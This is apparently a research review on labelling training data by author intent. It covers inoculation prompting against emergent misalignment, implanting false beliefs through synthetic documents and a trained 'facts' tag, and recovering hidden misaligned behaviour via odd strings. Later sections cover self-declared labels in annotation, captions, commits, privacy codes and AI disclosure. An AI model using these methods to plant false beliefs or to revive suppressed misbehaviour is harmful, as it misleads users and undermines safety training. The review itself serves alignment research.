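| Neutral instruction | 95% |
| Request for flattery | 66% on average |
| Request for evil, drawn from three versions | about 34% |

A label with the wrong content is therefore nearly useless. Flattery was an odd exception, with scores ranging from 12 to 84 depending on the exact prompt. Grant and colleagues confirmed that prompts asking for evil lower the loss on evil text, as the explanation requires.

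But explaining away can't account for the whole effect. Most of the remaining evil disappeared when the researchers changed the system prompt between training and testing, and scores also fell for several of the irrelevant prompts. The model had partly learned to be evil only in the setting where it was trained. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes from earlier work that good habits can become attached to a prompt in the same way. Grant and colleagues also saw this when a single fixed prompt stopped the evil almost completely but kept the model from learning a harmless habit of writing in capitals.

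Disclaimers are harder to explain this way. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer summarised the false claim before the document repeated it, which should have made the document much less surprising, but the models still believed the plausible claims. Making a text predictable may therefore be enough to limit a habit but not a factual belief, or it may work only when the model treats the label as an instruction.

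### Labels with a learned meaning

Putting "You always speak in Spanish" in training prompts limits how much a model learns to speak Spanish from the training answers, because the model already knows what the instruction means. A new label has to acquire a meaning first. Tan and colleagues taught a small model to write in capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers with both traits. Including "You are Bob" in the prompts at this stage limited the learning of Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and they could not explain why.

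O'Brien and colleagues used a larger version of the same idea when they taught a model about a quarantine token through documents. The documents did not have to match the later training data exactly. Models trained on documents about AIs that, while in quarantine, deceived people or helped criminals also became less likely to give risky advice outside quarantine.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tagged definitions of made-up aliases to show that a model can also learn a label's meaning from how well the labelled text agrees with other text. The effect was small, but it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. It held across 20 repetitions with different random choices, became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and grew with model size.

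Taking the tag into account lowered the loss here, unlike in the disclaimer experiments, because a model that believed the false definitions would be worse at predicting the answers about the same people. The documents of Slocum and colleagues gave the model no such reason to distrust a source, and replacing the fictional people and institutions in them with famous ones did not affect whether the model believed them.

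When the tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition was consistent with the answers it had seen. A few lies may therefore mislead a model more if someone gives them a usually accurate tag than if they have no tag.

The learning was also fragile, appearing in the main test only when the famous name came last in the definition. In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", which puts the negation inside the sentence. The model linked an alias to a name more strongly after "is", but the wording made no difference to its answers about facts such as the person's country. Mayne and colleagues used more recent models and full documents instead of one-line definitions, and found a much clearer benefit from negation inside the sentence.

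Sutradhar and Roger provide the strongest evidence that a label can acquire a general meaning. They wanted a model that would believe any claim placed in a special "facts" tag. They generated about 10,000 false claims, wrote hundreds of documents for each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each document with its claim in the tag. They left the tag out of the loss and added some true claims so that the tag would not come to mean "false".

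They then put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them as its own knowledge, without referring to the prompt. The rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, so the tag's meaning had generalized beyond the training claims. These beliefs were less stable than ones implanted by training on a single claim, and the model gave them up more often when a user objected.

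This result is encouraging for intent labels because it shows that a model can learn from many examples to apply a label to new content. Similar training might teach a model that a tag means "the following did not happen", if the training data includes text in which it matters whether the events happened.

### When the label returns

Inoculation keeps a learned behavior from appearing in ordinary use, but usually doesn't remove it from the model. Tan and colleagues found that they could still elicit misalignment with prompts that had not appeared in training and didn't ask for it, including one about code security. They saw similar patterns in models trained on insecure code with an honest statement that it was for teaching. The statement had made those models safer by default without removing what they had learned.

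Anyone can type an English training label, and doing so can trigger misaligned answers. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three models with about 30 billion parameters on dangerous advice and odd artistic tastes, using an improved form of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. Where the test was informative, between 12% and 32% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the prompt included the training label or something close to it.

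They then replaced the English label with a new token that users cannot type. Before fine-tuning, they gave the token its meaning by training it on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the bad trait and one without, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They fine-tuned the model with the token as the label, then removed the token. Typing the English label now produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time, and for one model's sports advice the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

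Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. In two of the three models, an attacker with a copy of the model could recover part of the behaviour by searching for strange strings of text. The method also failed against flattery and harassment, and one model lost some of the good behaviours in the training data. The problem matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

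Developers could prevent users from using a label that marks examples of what not to do, as Africa and Holmes did with their token, but still let them steer the model with harmless labels such as "satire".

### Accurate labels that take over

Labels had too little influence on the models in the disclaimer experiments, but they can also have too much. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on commonsense multiple-choice questions. They wrote "(Reward: 5)" next to the right option and "(Reward: 0)" next to each of the others. All the reward marks and training answers were correct.

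They then moved the high mark to a wrong option. The models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without marks. Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" instead of "Reward" followed the mark just as often, so the word "Reward" wasn't responsible. They also told two of the models to ignore the mark, but those models still followed it on 97% and 100% of questions.

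An ordinary test would have missed the models' reliance on the marks, because they still got 72% to 78% of the questions right without any. On a set of science questions without marks, one model scored 86% after training with marks that were always right and 91% after training with marks that were right half the time. When a wrong option was marked, the first version chose it 95% of the time and the second 5%. The damage was easier to see in school mathematics, where accuracy without marks was between 32% and 41% after training with the fully accurate marks, compared with more than 80% after training with the less reliable ones.

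The contrast with *Negation Neglect* probably comes from what the label helps to predict. Jia and Wu placed a mark beside the answer the model had to produce, so following the mark always gave the right answer and was perhaps easier than solving the problem. A warning above a false document barely helps the model predict the words that follow. In both cases the models learned what reduced the training loss rather than what a sensible reader would have taken from the label.

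An intent label reveals much less than a mark on the right answer, so a model is unlikely to depend on it as completely. The experiments also used small models and short answers. But the effect still suggests a problem for honest labelling. If nearly all authors label satire correctly, a model can learn to check the label and neglect the text, and a hoaxer who later puts "report" at the top of a prompt may then fool it easily. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same weakness when a mostly reliable tag made the exceptions more persuasive. A model may come to depend on labels even if few documents carry them, since accuracy under misleading marks already seemed to drop when only 1% of the training questions were marked.

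### Designing a label that works

For factual claims, the position of the label matters most. The safest version of the Romney story would state in each sentence that the events are invented, but satirists don't write that way, so a model trained on it would not learn how satire sounds. A developer could instead keep the original under its "satire" tag and add short companion texts, such as a question and answer establishing that Romney didn't make the remark. If the results with aliases carry over to real text, adding companion texts to some labelled stories would also make the model more careful with labelled stories without them.

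For habits, a label should go in the prompt as a direct request for the behaviour. Its wording needs testing, which is a reason to give authors a short fixed list of intents instead of a blank field. An author could choose "example of what not to do", and the developer could translate this into whatever instruction protects the model best. Developers would also have to teach the model any label that isn't already clear in ordinary language.

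Ideally, a model trained on labeled satire would write satire when the label is present and otherwise identify the satirical stories as jokes. The inoculation experiments show that a model can learn this kind of separation for habits, but the disclaimer experiments show that it can fail for facts. Developers should test a model with the label present, absent and deliberately wrong, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Jia and Wu recommend this kind of comparison for any metadata that a model can see. It would show whether the model ignores the label or follows it too readily.

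## Comparisons of authors' labels with labels supplied by others

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that trains the same language model on authors' labels and on outsiders' labels for the same documents. Annotation studies come close because they collect both kinds of label for the same texts, but they don't train a language model on each set. Studies of image captions and code changes do train models on authors' words and on machines' words, but those authors were describing a picture or a program rather than declaring an intention.

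### Questions for chatbot users

Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) collected labels from authors as they wrote for *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*. They worked with Echo Group, a company whose free chatbot recommends products. After some messages, a language model wrote four quick questions about what the user wanted or felt, and the user earned 8 cents for each answer. Users completed 84% of the roughly 55,000 sets of questions they saw, so people will label their own words if the task is short and paid.

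To find out how well outsiders can guess such labels, the researchers took 1,962 four-choice questions about feelings and motives, six from each of 327 users. For example, the program asked a user who had typed "How to make a blanket?" whether they wanted to relax, make a gift, use the blanket themselves or satisfy their curiosity. Outsiders then read the conversation and guessed the user's answer. The outsiders were three language models, 196 crowdworkers from an online marketplace for small tasks, and 30 "experts", volunteers whom the researchers had briefed personally. All three models and three crowdworkers answered each question, and three experts answered each of 300 questions.

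| Who guessed | Matched the author's answer | Matched it when all three agreed | Agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 42.76% | 50.5% | 0.36 |
| Experts | 42.33% | 63.0% | 0.12 |
| Crowdworkers | 33.18% | 37.4% | 0.07 |

Random guessing would score 25%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. (The paper's text swaps the first two accuracy figures, but the difference between them is too small to matter.)

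Low scores are to be expected if the text doesn't contain the answer. The question "How to make a blanket?" doesn't show whether the blanket is a present, so even a better reader couldn't tell. But the answer options also overlap. One user asking about coffee as a hair dye had to choose between "Frustrated", "A bit annoyed", "Neutral" and "Wanting to avoid it" to describe their feelings about the smell, and might well choose differently the next day. Some of the mismatch is therefore noise in the users' own answers. The crowdworkers are also a weak comparison, since they finished 30 questions in about nine minutes and the researchers doubt that they read everything. The language models had at most 70 billion parameters, so current ones might guess better.

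Ma and colleagues then tested whether the authors' labels carry useful information. They asked language models to predict a user's answer to one question, given five other questions to the same user and labels for those five. The largest model's accuracy was 46.9% with the user's own answers as labels, 43.6% with experts' guesses, 42.7% with language models' guesses, and 40.8% with crowdworkers' guesses. The two smaller models also did best with the user's own answers, but for the smallest, the difference from the experts' labels was within the variation between runs.

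Giving the three models users' own answers as examples raised their average accuracy modestly, from 42.76% without examples to 45.4%. With language models' guesses as examples, the average was 41.3%, so the guesses don't seem to have helped, as information theory would predict for labels computed from the text.

Both tests treat the author's answer as the truth, which is a serious weakness in the second. If a user always picks "just curious" to collect the 8 cents quickly, their earlier answers will predict their later ones better than any outsider's guesses can, even if none of the answers is true. The researchers could have checked for this by predicting each crowdworker's later answers from the same worker's earlier ones. If those predictions also beat the alternatives, the result would reflect people's consistency more than their self-knowledge.

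Clicks on advertisements measure success without relying on the answers being true. Ma and colleagues trained a recommendation system on the users' labels, and users clicked on 7.52% of its advertisements, compared with 1.40% of those from an established advertising company. But a language model rewrote the system's advertisements to fit the conversation, while the company supplied banners that it matched by keyword, so users may prefer advertisements that read like part of the chat. The banners also ran for only eight days and got 24 clicks. Three of the six authors also list Echo Group as an affiliation, so they have a stake in the method.

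Ma and colleagues did not test whether the source of the labels affects clicks. Echo Group could test this by training a second copy of its recommendation system on a language model's guesses at the same answers, while keeping the style of the advertisements the same. Any difference in clicks would then come from who supplied the labels.

### Emotions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared authors' emotion labels for their own social media posts with labels from other people and language models. They recruited 123 people in the United States, who uploaded 729 of their own posts and ticked every emotion they had expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post from the same list. Agreement between the majority-vote labels and the participants'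 own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, depending on the emotion.

| Who labelled | Authors' emotions they found | Emotions they named that the author had ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50% | 38% |
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 29% | 38% |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 24% | 36% |

These figures are averages over the emotions. The language models did better than people on most emotions, mainly because they missed fewer of them, but people similar to the author equalled or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. So a developer who can't ask authors would probably do better with a language model than with hired readers, and the models in this study are already at least two generations out of date. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

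Outsiders did well at matching the author's labels when the author named the feeling, for example with "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labeled with love, excitement and optimism. A reader can see that the author is pleased but would be unlikely to guess optimism.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the authors are right, though. Many of them ticked "neutral" on posts with clear signs of emotion. Li and colleagues suspected that some labels were spurious, but kept them because nobody can check what a person felt. The posts could also be up to a year old, and after that long an author is partly guessing too. Ma and colleagues avoided this delay by asking immediately, which seems better for intent labels as well. Publishing software could prompt for a label when the author presses "publish".

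### Sarcasm

Sarcasm labels are probably the closest published parallel to the "satire" label, because whether a remark is sarcastic depends on what its author meant. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three others they had posted. The users also had to explain the sarcastic tweet and rewrite it to say the same thing directly. One user had thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. The user explained that the writer had berated them there, which the tweet doesn't mention.

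For a test set of 459 tweets, the researchers asked three outside readers to judge each tweet and took the majority view.

| | Readers judged it sarcastic | Readers judged it not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. By a rough break-even calculation, if every sarcastic author declared it, about 71 of the 372 other authors, or 19%, would have to declare sarcasm falsely before declarations of sarcasm were wrong as often as the readers' sarcastic labels. Declared labels can therefore tolerate many false declarations here, provided that authors fill them in.

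Authors may not label their sarcasm unprompted. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in Oprea and Magdy's full dataset carried a hashtag such as #sarcasm, which is about the nearest thing ordinary users have to an intent label. People who add the hashtag may do so because they worry that readers will otherwise miss the joke, in which case a corpus of voluntary labels would contain only that kind of sarcasm. A hashtag can also name the topic instead of the tone, as in a complaint about sarcasm. In an older dataset that Oprea and Magdy examined, annotators judged 58% of the tweets with such hashtags not to be sarcastic, after the dataset's creators had removed the hashtags from the text.

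Oprea and Magdy also had a trained linguist check the authors' labels in *iSarcasm* by reading each explanation and rejecting the unclear or unjustified ones. They kept 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets, a loss of 37%, and lost only one of the 3,708 others. Most of the lost tweets presumably failed the linguist's check. The dataset is therefore evidence for declared labels that someone has vetted using a written explanation. A bare label typed into a metadata field would be less reliable.

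Oprea and Magdy also tested several classifiers that had done well on earlier datasets, whose labels came from hashtags or outside readers. Their F-scores (a combined measure of how much sarcasm a classifier finds and how often it is right when it flags sarcasm) had reached 0.874 on those datasets. On *iSarcasm* the best score was 0.364, compared with 0.616 for human readers. Some of the drop is due to sarcasm being rare in the test set, which makes high scores harder to reach. A program that called every tweet sarcastic would score 0.32. Rarity can't explain the whole drop, because one classifier fell from 0.788 to 0.286 even though its earlier dataset also had only about 20% sarcasm.

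The usual reading of the result is that a classifier trained on perceived sarcasm fails on intended sarcasm. This assumes that the researchers did not retrain the classifiers on the authors' labels before testing them, which the main text of *iSarcasm* leaves unclear. If they did, the result instead means that intended sarcasm is hard to detect from the text even with the right labels, at least with a few thousand training examples. The classifiers were small networks that predate large language models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The human readers' errors are more durable evidence because they come largely from missing information.

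A developer who wants steerability might still prefer the readers' labels, because someone who asks a model for a sarcastic reply usually wants other people to notice the sarcasm. If this test set is typical, readers would miss the sarcasm in three out of ten of the examples used to train a model on honest declarations. Training on perceived sarcasm would teach the model what sounds sarcastic. The authors' labels are the better guide for understanding a user's own sarcastic message. Tweets that author and readers agree are sarcastic are probably the best examples for teaching a model to write sarcasm, and a developer needs both labels to find them.

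### Captions for pictures

Developers of image models have compared authors' descriptions with machine-written ones at a much larger scale, and have trained models on both. Web pages often carry alt text, a short description in the page's code that can stand in for a picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI replaced most of this text with machine-written captions to train its image generator DALL-E 3. In one example, the alt text for a photograph of a bathtub was "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". OpenAI's captioning program wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor."

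"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" (2023) compares three models trained on the same images that differed only in their captions. One used only the original captions, and the others used 95% short or 95% detailed machine-written captions. Another program scored how well the generated pictures matched their prompts. Both models trained with machine captions did slightly better than the first on prompts written by people, and much better on detailed machine-written prompts. In a further test of mixtures with 65% to 95% machine captions, a higher share always improved the results. The researchers kept 5% of the original captions when training DALL-E 3 so that it wouldn't depend on quirks of their captioning program, such as always starting with "a".

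In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023), Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues found a less one-sided result for models that match pictures with text. They trained one model on web captions and another on machine captions, each time using only the 30% of pairs in which caption and picture fitted best. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, the two models scored 27.3% and 27.5% respectively. Across 38 tasks, the model trained on machine captions scored 2.8 points higher on average. Machine captions helped most with retrieval, which is finding the right picture for a caption or the reverse. Switching from web to machine captions for the same images raised retrieval scores by a factor of more than 1.5.

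The best overall results came from keeping web captions that fitted their pictures well and using machine captions for many of the other images. Each machine caption described its picture better, but as a group they were less varied than captions from millions of different people. On ImageNet, adding machine captions to the best web captions gained 2.5 points with 400 million pairs but only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the lack of variety as one possible reason for the smaller gain.

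Newer comparisons mostly favour machine captions. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that synthetic captions gave a gain of at least 6.2% over alt text across 15 tasks, using the same images. But *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a study of industrial-scale vision models, found that, compared with captions written by users, machine captions improved retrieval but made the model worse at classifying videos. The researchers blamed repetitive phrasing and had a language model rewrite the captions. According to *i1* (2026), which describes an openly documented image generator, most image generators now use machine captions. Models trained on long captions can do worse on short prompts, so another model has to expand what the user types. The choice of captioning program also has a large effect on the result.

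These tests reward a complete description of what is visible, so they don't show that inferred labels are better than declared ones for every purpose. The bathtub page's author wasn't trying to write such a description. The alt text "Now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" describes the bathtub poorly, but it is a strong sign that the page is an advertisement. The machine caption leaves that sign out, so a developer who wanted to label the page's purpose would do better with the original alt text.

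Authors can also know facts about a picture that a captioning program has to make up. Betker and colleagues found that their program often invented the species of a plant in a botanical drawing, even when the correct name was printed on it, and did the same with birds. As a result, DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing named species. Someone who photographs a rare orchid usually knows what it is, although many web captions would not name the species.

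### Messages about code

Programmers record the purpose of their work more often than most authors do. When they save a change to a shared project (a "commit"), they attach a message such as "Fix the login error". *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used these messages as training instructions. Given the old code and the message, the model learned to produce the new code.

OctoPack collected 4 terabytes of commits and kept the 2 gigabytes whose messages were several words long, began with a command such as "Verify", and didn't refer to anything outside the change. It then trained StarCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 of these commits and some general chat data. The model's success rate at fixing bugs rose from 8.7% to 30.4% in Python, and from 13.4% to 27.0% on average over six programming languages.

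Muennighoff and colleagues compared the commits with other training data, including about 5,000 instructions and answers that StarCoder had generated. All the datasets gave similar gains at writing new code, but the commits gave much larger gains at fixing bugs. About a fifth of the commits were bug fixes, which probably explains the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a programmer's message is better than a machine's description of the same change.

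Two years later, a comparison using stronger synthetic data had the opposite result. In *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits*, Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to write flawed programs, corrected versions and instructions for turning the first into the second. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model on either these examples or the filtered commits from *OctoPack*, and tested each version on three sets of editing problems.

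| Training data | HumanEvalFix | CanItEdit | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 |
| Programmers' commits | 59.8 | 37.6 | 21.1 |
| Synthetic examples | 68.3 | 41.4 | 33.8 |

The commits made the model worse on all three tests, and the synthetic examples made it worse on two. Aggarwal and colleagues blame uninformative messages and the limited quality and variety of code on GitHub. But the two datasets differ in both code and instructions, so comparing them can't separate these causes. A cleaner experiment would keep the programmers' code and have a language model rewrite only the messages.

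Programmers' messages may do badly partly because they are short. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.8 million code changes that people had made with AI agents such as Claude Code. The median description was 383 characters long, compared with 43 in the *OctoPack* commits, even after Muennighoff and colleagues had removed the least helpful messages. Zi and colleagues report that models trained on the agents' changes can outperform models trained on human commits, though here too the code differs as well as the descriptions.

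An agent's description of its own code change is closer to a declared label than to an inferred one, even though a machine wrote it. The agent wrote the code, usually after a person had explained what they wanted, while a program that infers a label sees only the finished change. This also suggests an easy way to collect intent labels. An AI system that helps someone draft an article has often been told what the article is for, and could record this in a label for the author to check.

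### What authors know

Authors know best what a text was for and whether they meant it sincerely or ironically. The examples of the blanket question and the book signing show why readers can't reliably infer these things. Authors also know whether a story is invented or an insult is a quotation. The evidence favours asking the author about these properties, but it comes mostly from tweets, posts and chat messages. The author's advantage may be smaller for a 3,000-word article than for a tweet, because longer documents give readers more context.

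An honest label of an author's intent does not show whether a text is harmful, because the harm happens to readers. A person who posts a joke about a minority may sincerely label it "joke" even though it hurts people. Ma and colleagues accept that identifying hate speech needs a third party, and Oprea and Magdy make a similar point about how different audiences interpret a post. Classifiers' mistakes about toxicity are therefore a poor reason to rely on authors' labels instead.

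Someone other than the author should also judge accuracy and quality. An author who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous will choose the label "inform" in good faith. Captions and commit messages show that people can know something and still describe it badly, and few authors would call their own work poor. But none of these studies asked authors to rate the harm, accuracy or quality of their texts, so the reasons for not trusting such ratings come more from common sense than from data.

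Some useful labels require knowledge from both the author and an outsider. "Misinformation" usually means that a claim is false, which an outsider can check, and "disinformation" adds that the author knew it was false, which often only the author can confirm. To label the Romney story fully, a developer would need a fact-checker's verdict that it is false and the owners' statement that they meant it as a joke.

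## How honestly people fill in self-declared labels

In most of the annotation studies, authors had little reason to lie when they labelled their own words. Website owners and app developers often have a reason to lie when they label their sites and apps for browsers, app stores and search engines, and researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of these labels.

An author may leave a label blank, get it wrong by misunderstanding the question or making a slip, or deliberately give a false one. Developers of language models would have to deal with each failure differently. They can treat a document with a missing label like any other unlabelled document, and clearer forms can reduce mistakes. Deliberately false labels do the most harm because they tend to be on the documents where an accurate label matters most.

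### Privacy codes for browsers

In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). It let a website state its privacy practices in a form a browser could act on. The short version was a string of codes, mostly three letters each, that the site sent with a cookie (a small file a site stores on a visitor's computer). For example, FIN meant that the site collected financial information, and TEL meant that it might phone people to sell them things.

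Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide which cookies to block. By default, it blocked a third-party cookie, typically one from an advertiser, if the cookie had no code or if the code indicated that the company collected personal information without giving users a choice. An advertiser that collected information this way would therefore have its cookies blocked whether it omitted the code or filled it in honestly.

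False codes worked much better, because the browser checked only for forbidden combinations of codes. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check that the required ones were there, so meaningless statements passed. Amazon's entire statement was "AMZN". Facebook's was "HONK" in 2009 and "DSP LAW" a year later. The later codes covered how to settle a privacy dispute, but not what data Facebook collects.

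Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected the codes of 33,139 websites for *Token Attempt* and used a program to check them for errors visible in the codes themselves.

| Error | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Required information missing | 19.3% |
| Analyses individuals but collects nothing that identifies them | 12.0% |
| Contacts people but collects no contact details | 11.8% |
| Codes that don't exist | 11.6% |
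| At least one error of any kind | 33.7% |

About 98% of the faulty statements would have got a cookie past the browser's default settings. The error rate falls to 24% if each different statement is counted once per domain, because a few companies ran thousands of sites. Six domains produced 40% of all the faulty statements.

Some of the errors were plainly mistakes, such as OPT for OTP and TIA for TAI. Contradictory codes may also reflect confusion more than deceit. P3P also required each site to publish a full privacy policy in machine-readable form, but few did. Among sites with one type of contradiction, 40% had published one, compared with 27% of sites without any errors and 7% of sites that left out required information.

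Copying was a bigger problem than typing errors. More than a fifth of the sites used one of two statements that someone else had written to stop the browser from blocking cookies. Microsoft's support website recommended the first, "CAO PSA OUR", to fix a technical problem with cookies, although it lacked required information, and 2,756 of the sites used it. A blog post from the publisher O'Reilly offered the second, a longer string to help a cookie "survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 sites used it.

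These copied statements fall somewhere between honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods. An administrator who pastes one in without reading it doesn't know that it is untrue, but hasn't tried to make it accurate either. The difference hardly matters to anyone who relies on the label, because the label is wrong either way.

The O'Reilly string was also well formed, so the program did not flag it. Leon and colleagues therefore compared the codes of 41 sites with the sites' written privacy policies. They could make the comparison for only 19, and all 19 had discrepancies, 15 of them major. They had picked 30 sites that used the O'Reilly string and 11 popular sites with known errors, so the result is not an estimate for the whole web. But the discrepancies do mean that the 34% is a minimum.

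The browser's rule probably reduced the number of missing labels. A 2003 crawl found P3P on about 10% of websites, while 48 of the 100 most visited sites had the short codes in 2010. The two samples aren't really comparable, but Leon and colleagues also conclude that many administrators added codes because of the blocking. If so, the rule led sites to add labels but also to fill them in dishonestly.

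### Privacy labels for apps

Apple has required a privacy label for every new or updated app since December 2020. Developers fill it in themselves, and Apple doesn't verify it. In January 2024, about 995,000 of the 1.2 million apps in its store had a label, leaving about a sixth without one.

In *Honesty is the Best Policy*, Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023) checked Apple's privacy labels against the privacy policies of 474,669 apps. They trained language models on policies that law students had annotated, used the models to classify each paragraph of the apps' policies, and translated the results into Apple's categories. About 173,000 of the apps had the label "Data Not Collected", but by this method 97% of those had policies that indicated they did collect data. Across all the apps, nearly 229,000 had policies that described collecting data linked to a user's identity but had no such entry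 in their labels.

The 97% figure probably overstates how many of the labels were wrong, and it does not mean that 97% of these developers were lying. Lawyers write privacy policies broadly to protect the company, and one policy often covers several apps and services, so an app that collects nothing can link to a policy that describes a lot of data collection. About 65% of the policies resembled templates. The classifiers also processed each paragraph separately, so they could miss a later statement that the company anonymises the data, and their training examples were older than today's privacy laws. The comparison included only apps whose policies contained a recognisable passage about data collection.

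The headline figure also seems to count any app whose policy didn't clearly deny collecting data. A narrower count in the same results is that 131,310 of the "Data Not Collected" apps, or 76%, had policies that described collecting data linked to the user. (The paper's text puts this at 84%, which doesn't match its table.)

Studies of the apps themselves found somewhat lower but still high rates. Kollnig and others, cited by Ali and colleagues, examined 1,759 apps and found tracking software in 80% of those that claimed to collect nothing. Xiao and others compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the data the apps handled and found that 67% failed to disclose their practices accurately. These studies are better checks than a classifier that reads policies, although an app can contain tracking software without using it.

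Many of these errors are probably unintentional. In interviews that Ali and colleagues cite, developers misunderstood Apple's definitions and overlooked data collected by other companies' software. Small developers make most apps that provide stickers for messages, for example, and a hobbyist may not know what the advertising library in such an app does. Of these sticker apps, 83% had the "Data Not Collected" label, but the privacy policies of 66% described data linked to users.

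Innocent confusion should produce errors in both directions, but these errors mostly make the app look better. Developers also have a motive to underreport, since other research has found that disclosing the collection of sensitive data reduces demand for an app. The gap was especially large among paid apps, where only 4% had labels that disclosed collecting data linked to users, while 75% had policies that described it. The comparison can't show which developers were confused and which were unwilling to disclose.

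### Keywords that only search engines read

The keywords meta tag is a field in a web page's code where the owner can list the page's topics. Readers don't see it. Some search engines in the 1990s used it to decide which pages matched a query. This seemed sensible because a page's owner should know what the page is about.

Website owners soon began repeating the same word dozens of times in the keywords meta tag and adding popular search terms unrelated to the page. A false keyword took seconds to type and brought in visitors, and people who might have complained couldn't see it. Search engines turned to evidence that was harder to fake, such as the visible text and links from other sites. In 2009 Google announced that it ignored the tag when ranking pages.

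Search engines came to rely on inferred labels instead of the keywords tag, which site owners filled in themselves. Honest owners were affected too, because search engines could not tell their keywords from spam. An intent label in a page's code would have the same weakness if it affected how often AI systems repeated the page's claims. Showing the label to readers as well would help, since they might object to an advertisement labelled "independent advice".

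Developers who want to know an author's intent can't replace declared labels with inferred ones as easily as search engines could. Search engines needed only a page's topic, which they could infer from its text.

### Disclosing the use of AI

Many journals and newspapers now expect authors to say when they have used AI. This disclosure is a new kind of self-declared label, but it is usually missing.

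Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,000 newspaper articles. It flagged about 9% as wholly or partly machine-written. The researchers then checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand, and five mentioned AI. Pangram would have to be wrong very often to change this result. If people had written 20 of the 100 articles without AI, the disclosure rate among the rest would still be about 6%.

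Scientists seem no more forthcoming. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found disclosures of AI use in 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, or 0.1%. Not every author used AI, but if only one in ten did, 1% of them would have disclosed it. About 70% of the journals they studied had an AI policy, usually requiring disclosure, but AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in those journals as in the others.

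It's hard to say how many of these authors were hiding something. Some may have thought that correcting grammar with AI didn't count, and others may never have read the policy. But where a journal requires disclosure, readers will take silence to mean that the author didn't use AI, so a missing label can mislead them as a false one would. P3P had the same flaw, since leaving out a code amounted to claiming that the site didn't do what the code described. A form for intent labels should therefore treat a blank as "unknown" and never as "sincere" or "factual".

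### Paying for labels

Developers could reduce the number of missing labels by paying people to provide them. The chatbot users who labelled their own messages for Ma and colleagues earned 8 cents for each answer, whatever it was, so they gained nothing by answering falsely. But they could earn more by answering more questions, and some repeatedly sent phrases that they hoped would trigger the paid questions. The researchers banned the worst offenders and excluded them from the analysis.

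It is unclear how common this was. Ma and colleagues removed "several thousand" users in total, but for various reasons, including living outside the United States, hiding their location, and sending spam or machine-written messages. They don't say how many were after the money. For comparison, the system processed messages from about 22,000 users.

The payment therefore damaged the documents rather than the labels. A message that someone sends only to trigger a question has no real intent behind it, so even a careful answer about its purpose is worthless as training data. The problem would be worse for articles, because at 8 cents per label, someone could use a language model to generate and label thousands of them at a profit. A developer who pays for labels would have to pay only for documents that people had a reason to write anyway, such as articles published before the payments began.

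### Where an author could put a label

Website owners can already send machine-readable statements to AI companies in several ways, but nearly all of these statements concern permission. The oldest method is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a site that crawlers should not visit. Since early 2025, a working group called AI Preferences at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been trying to extend it.

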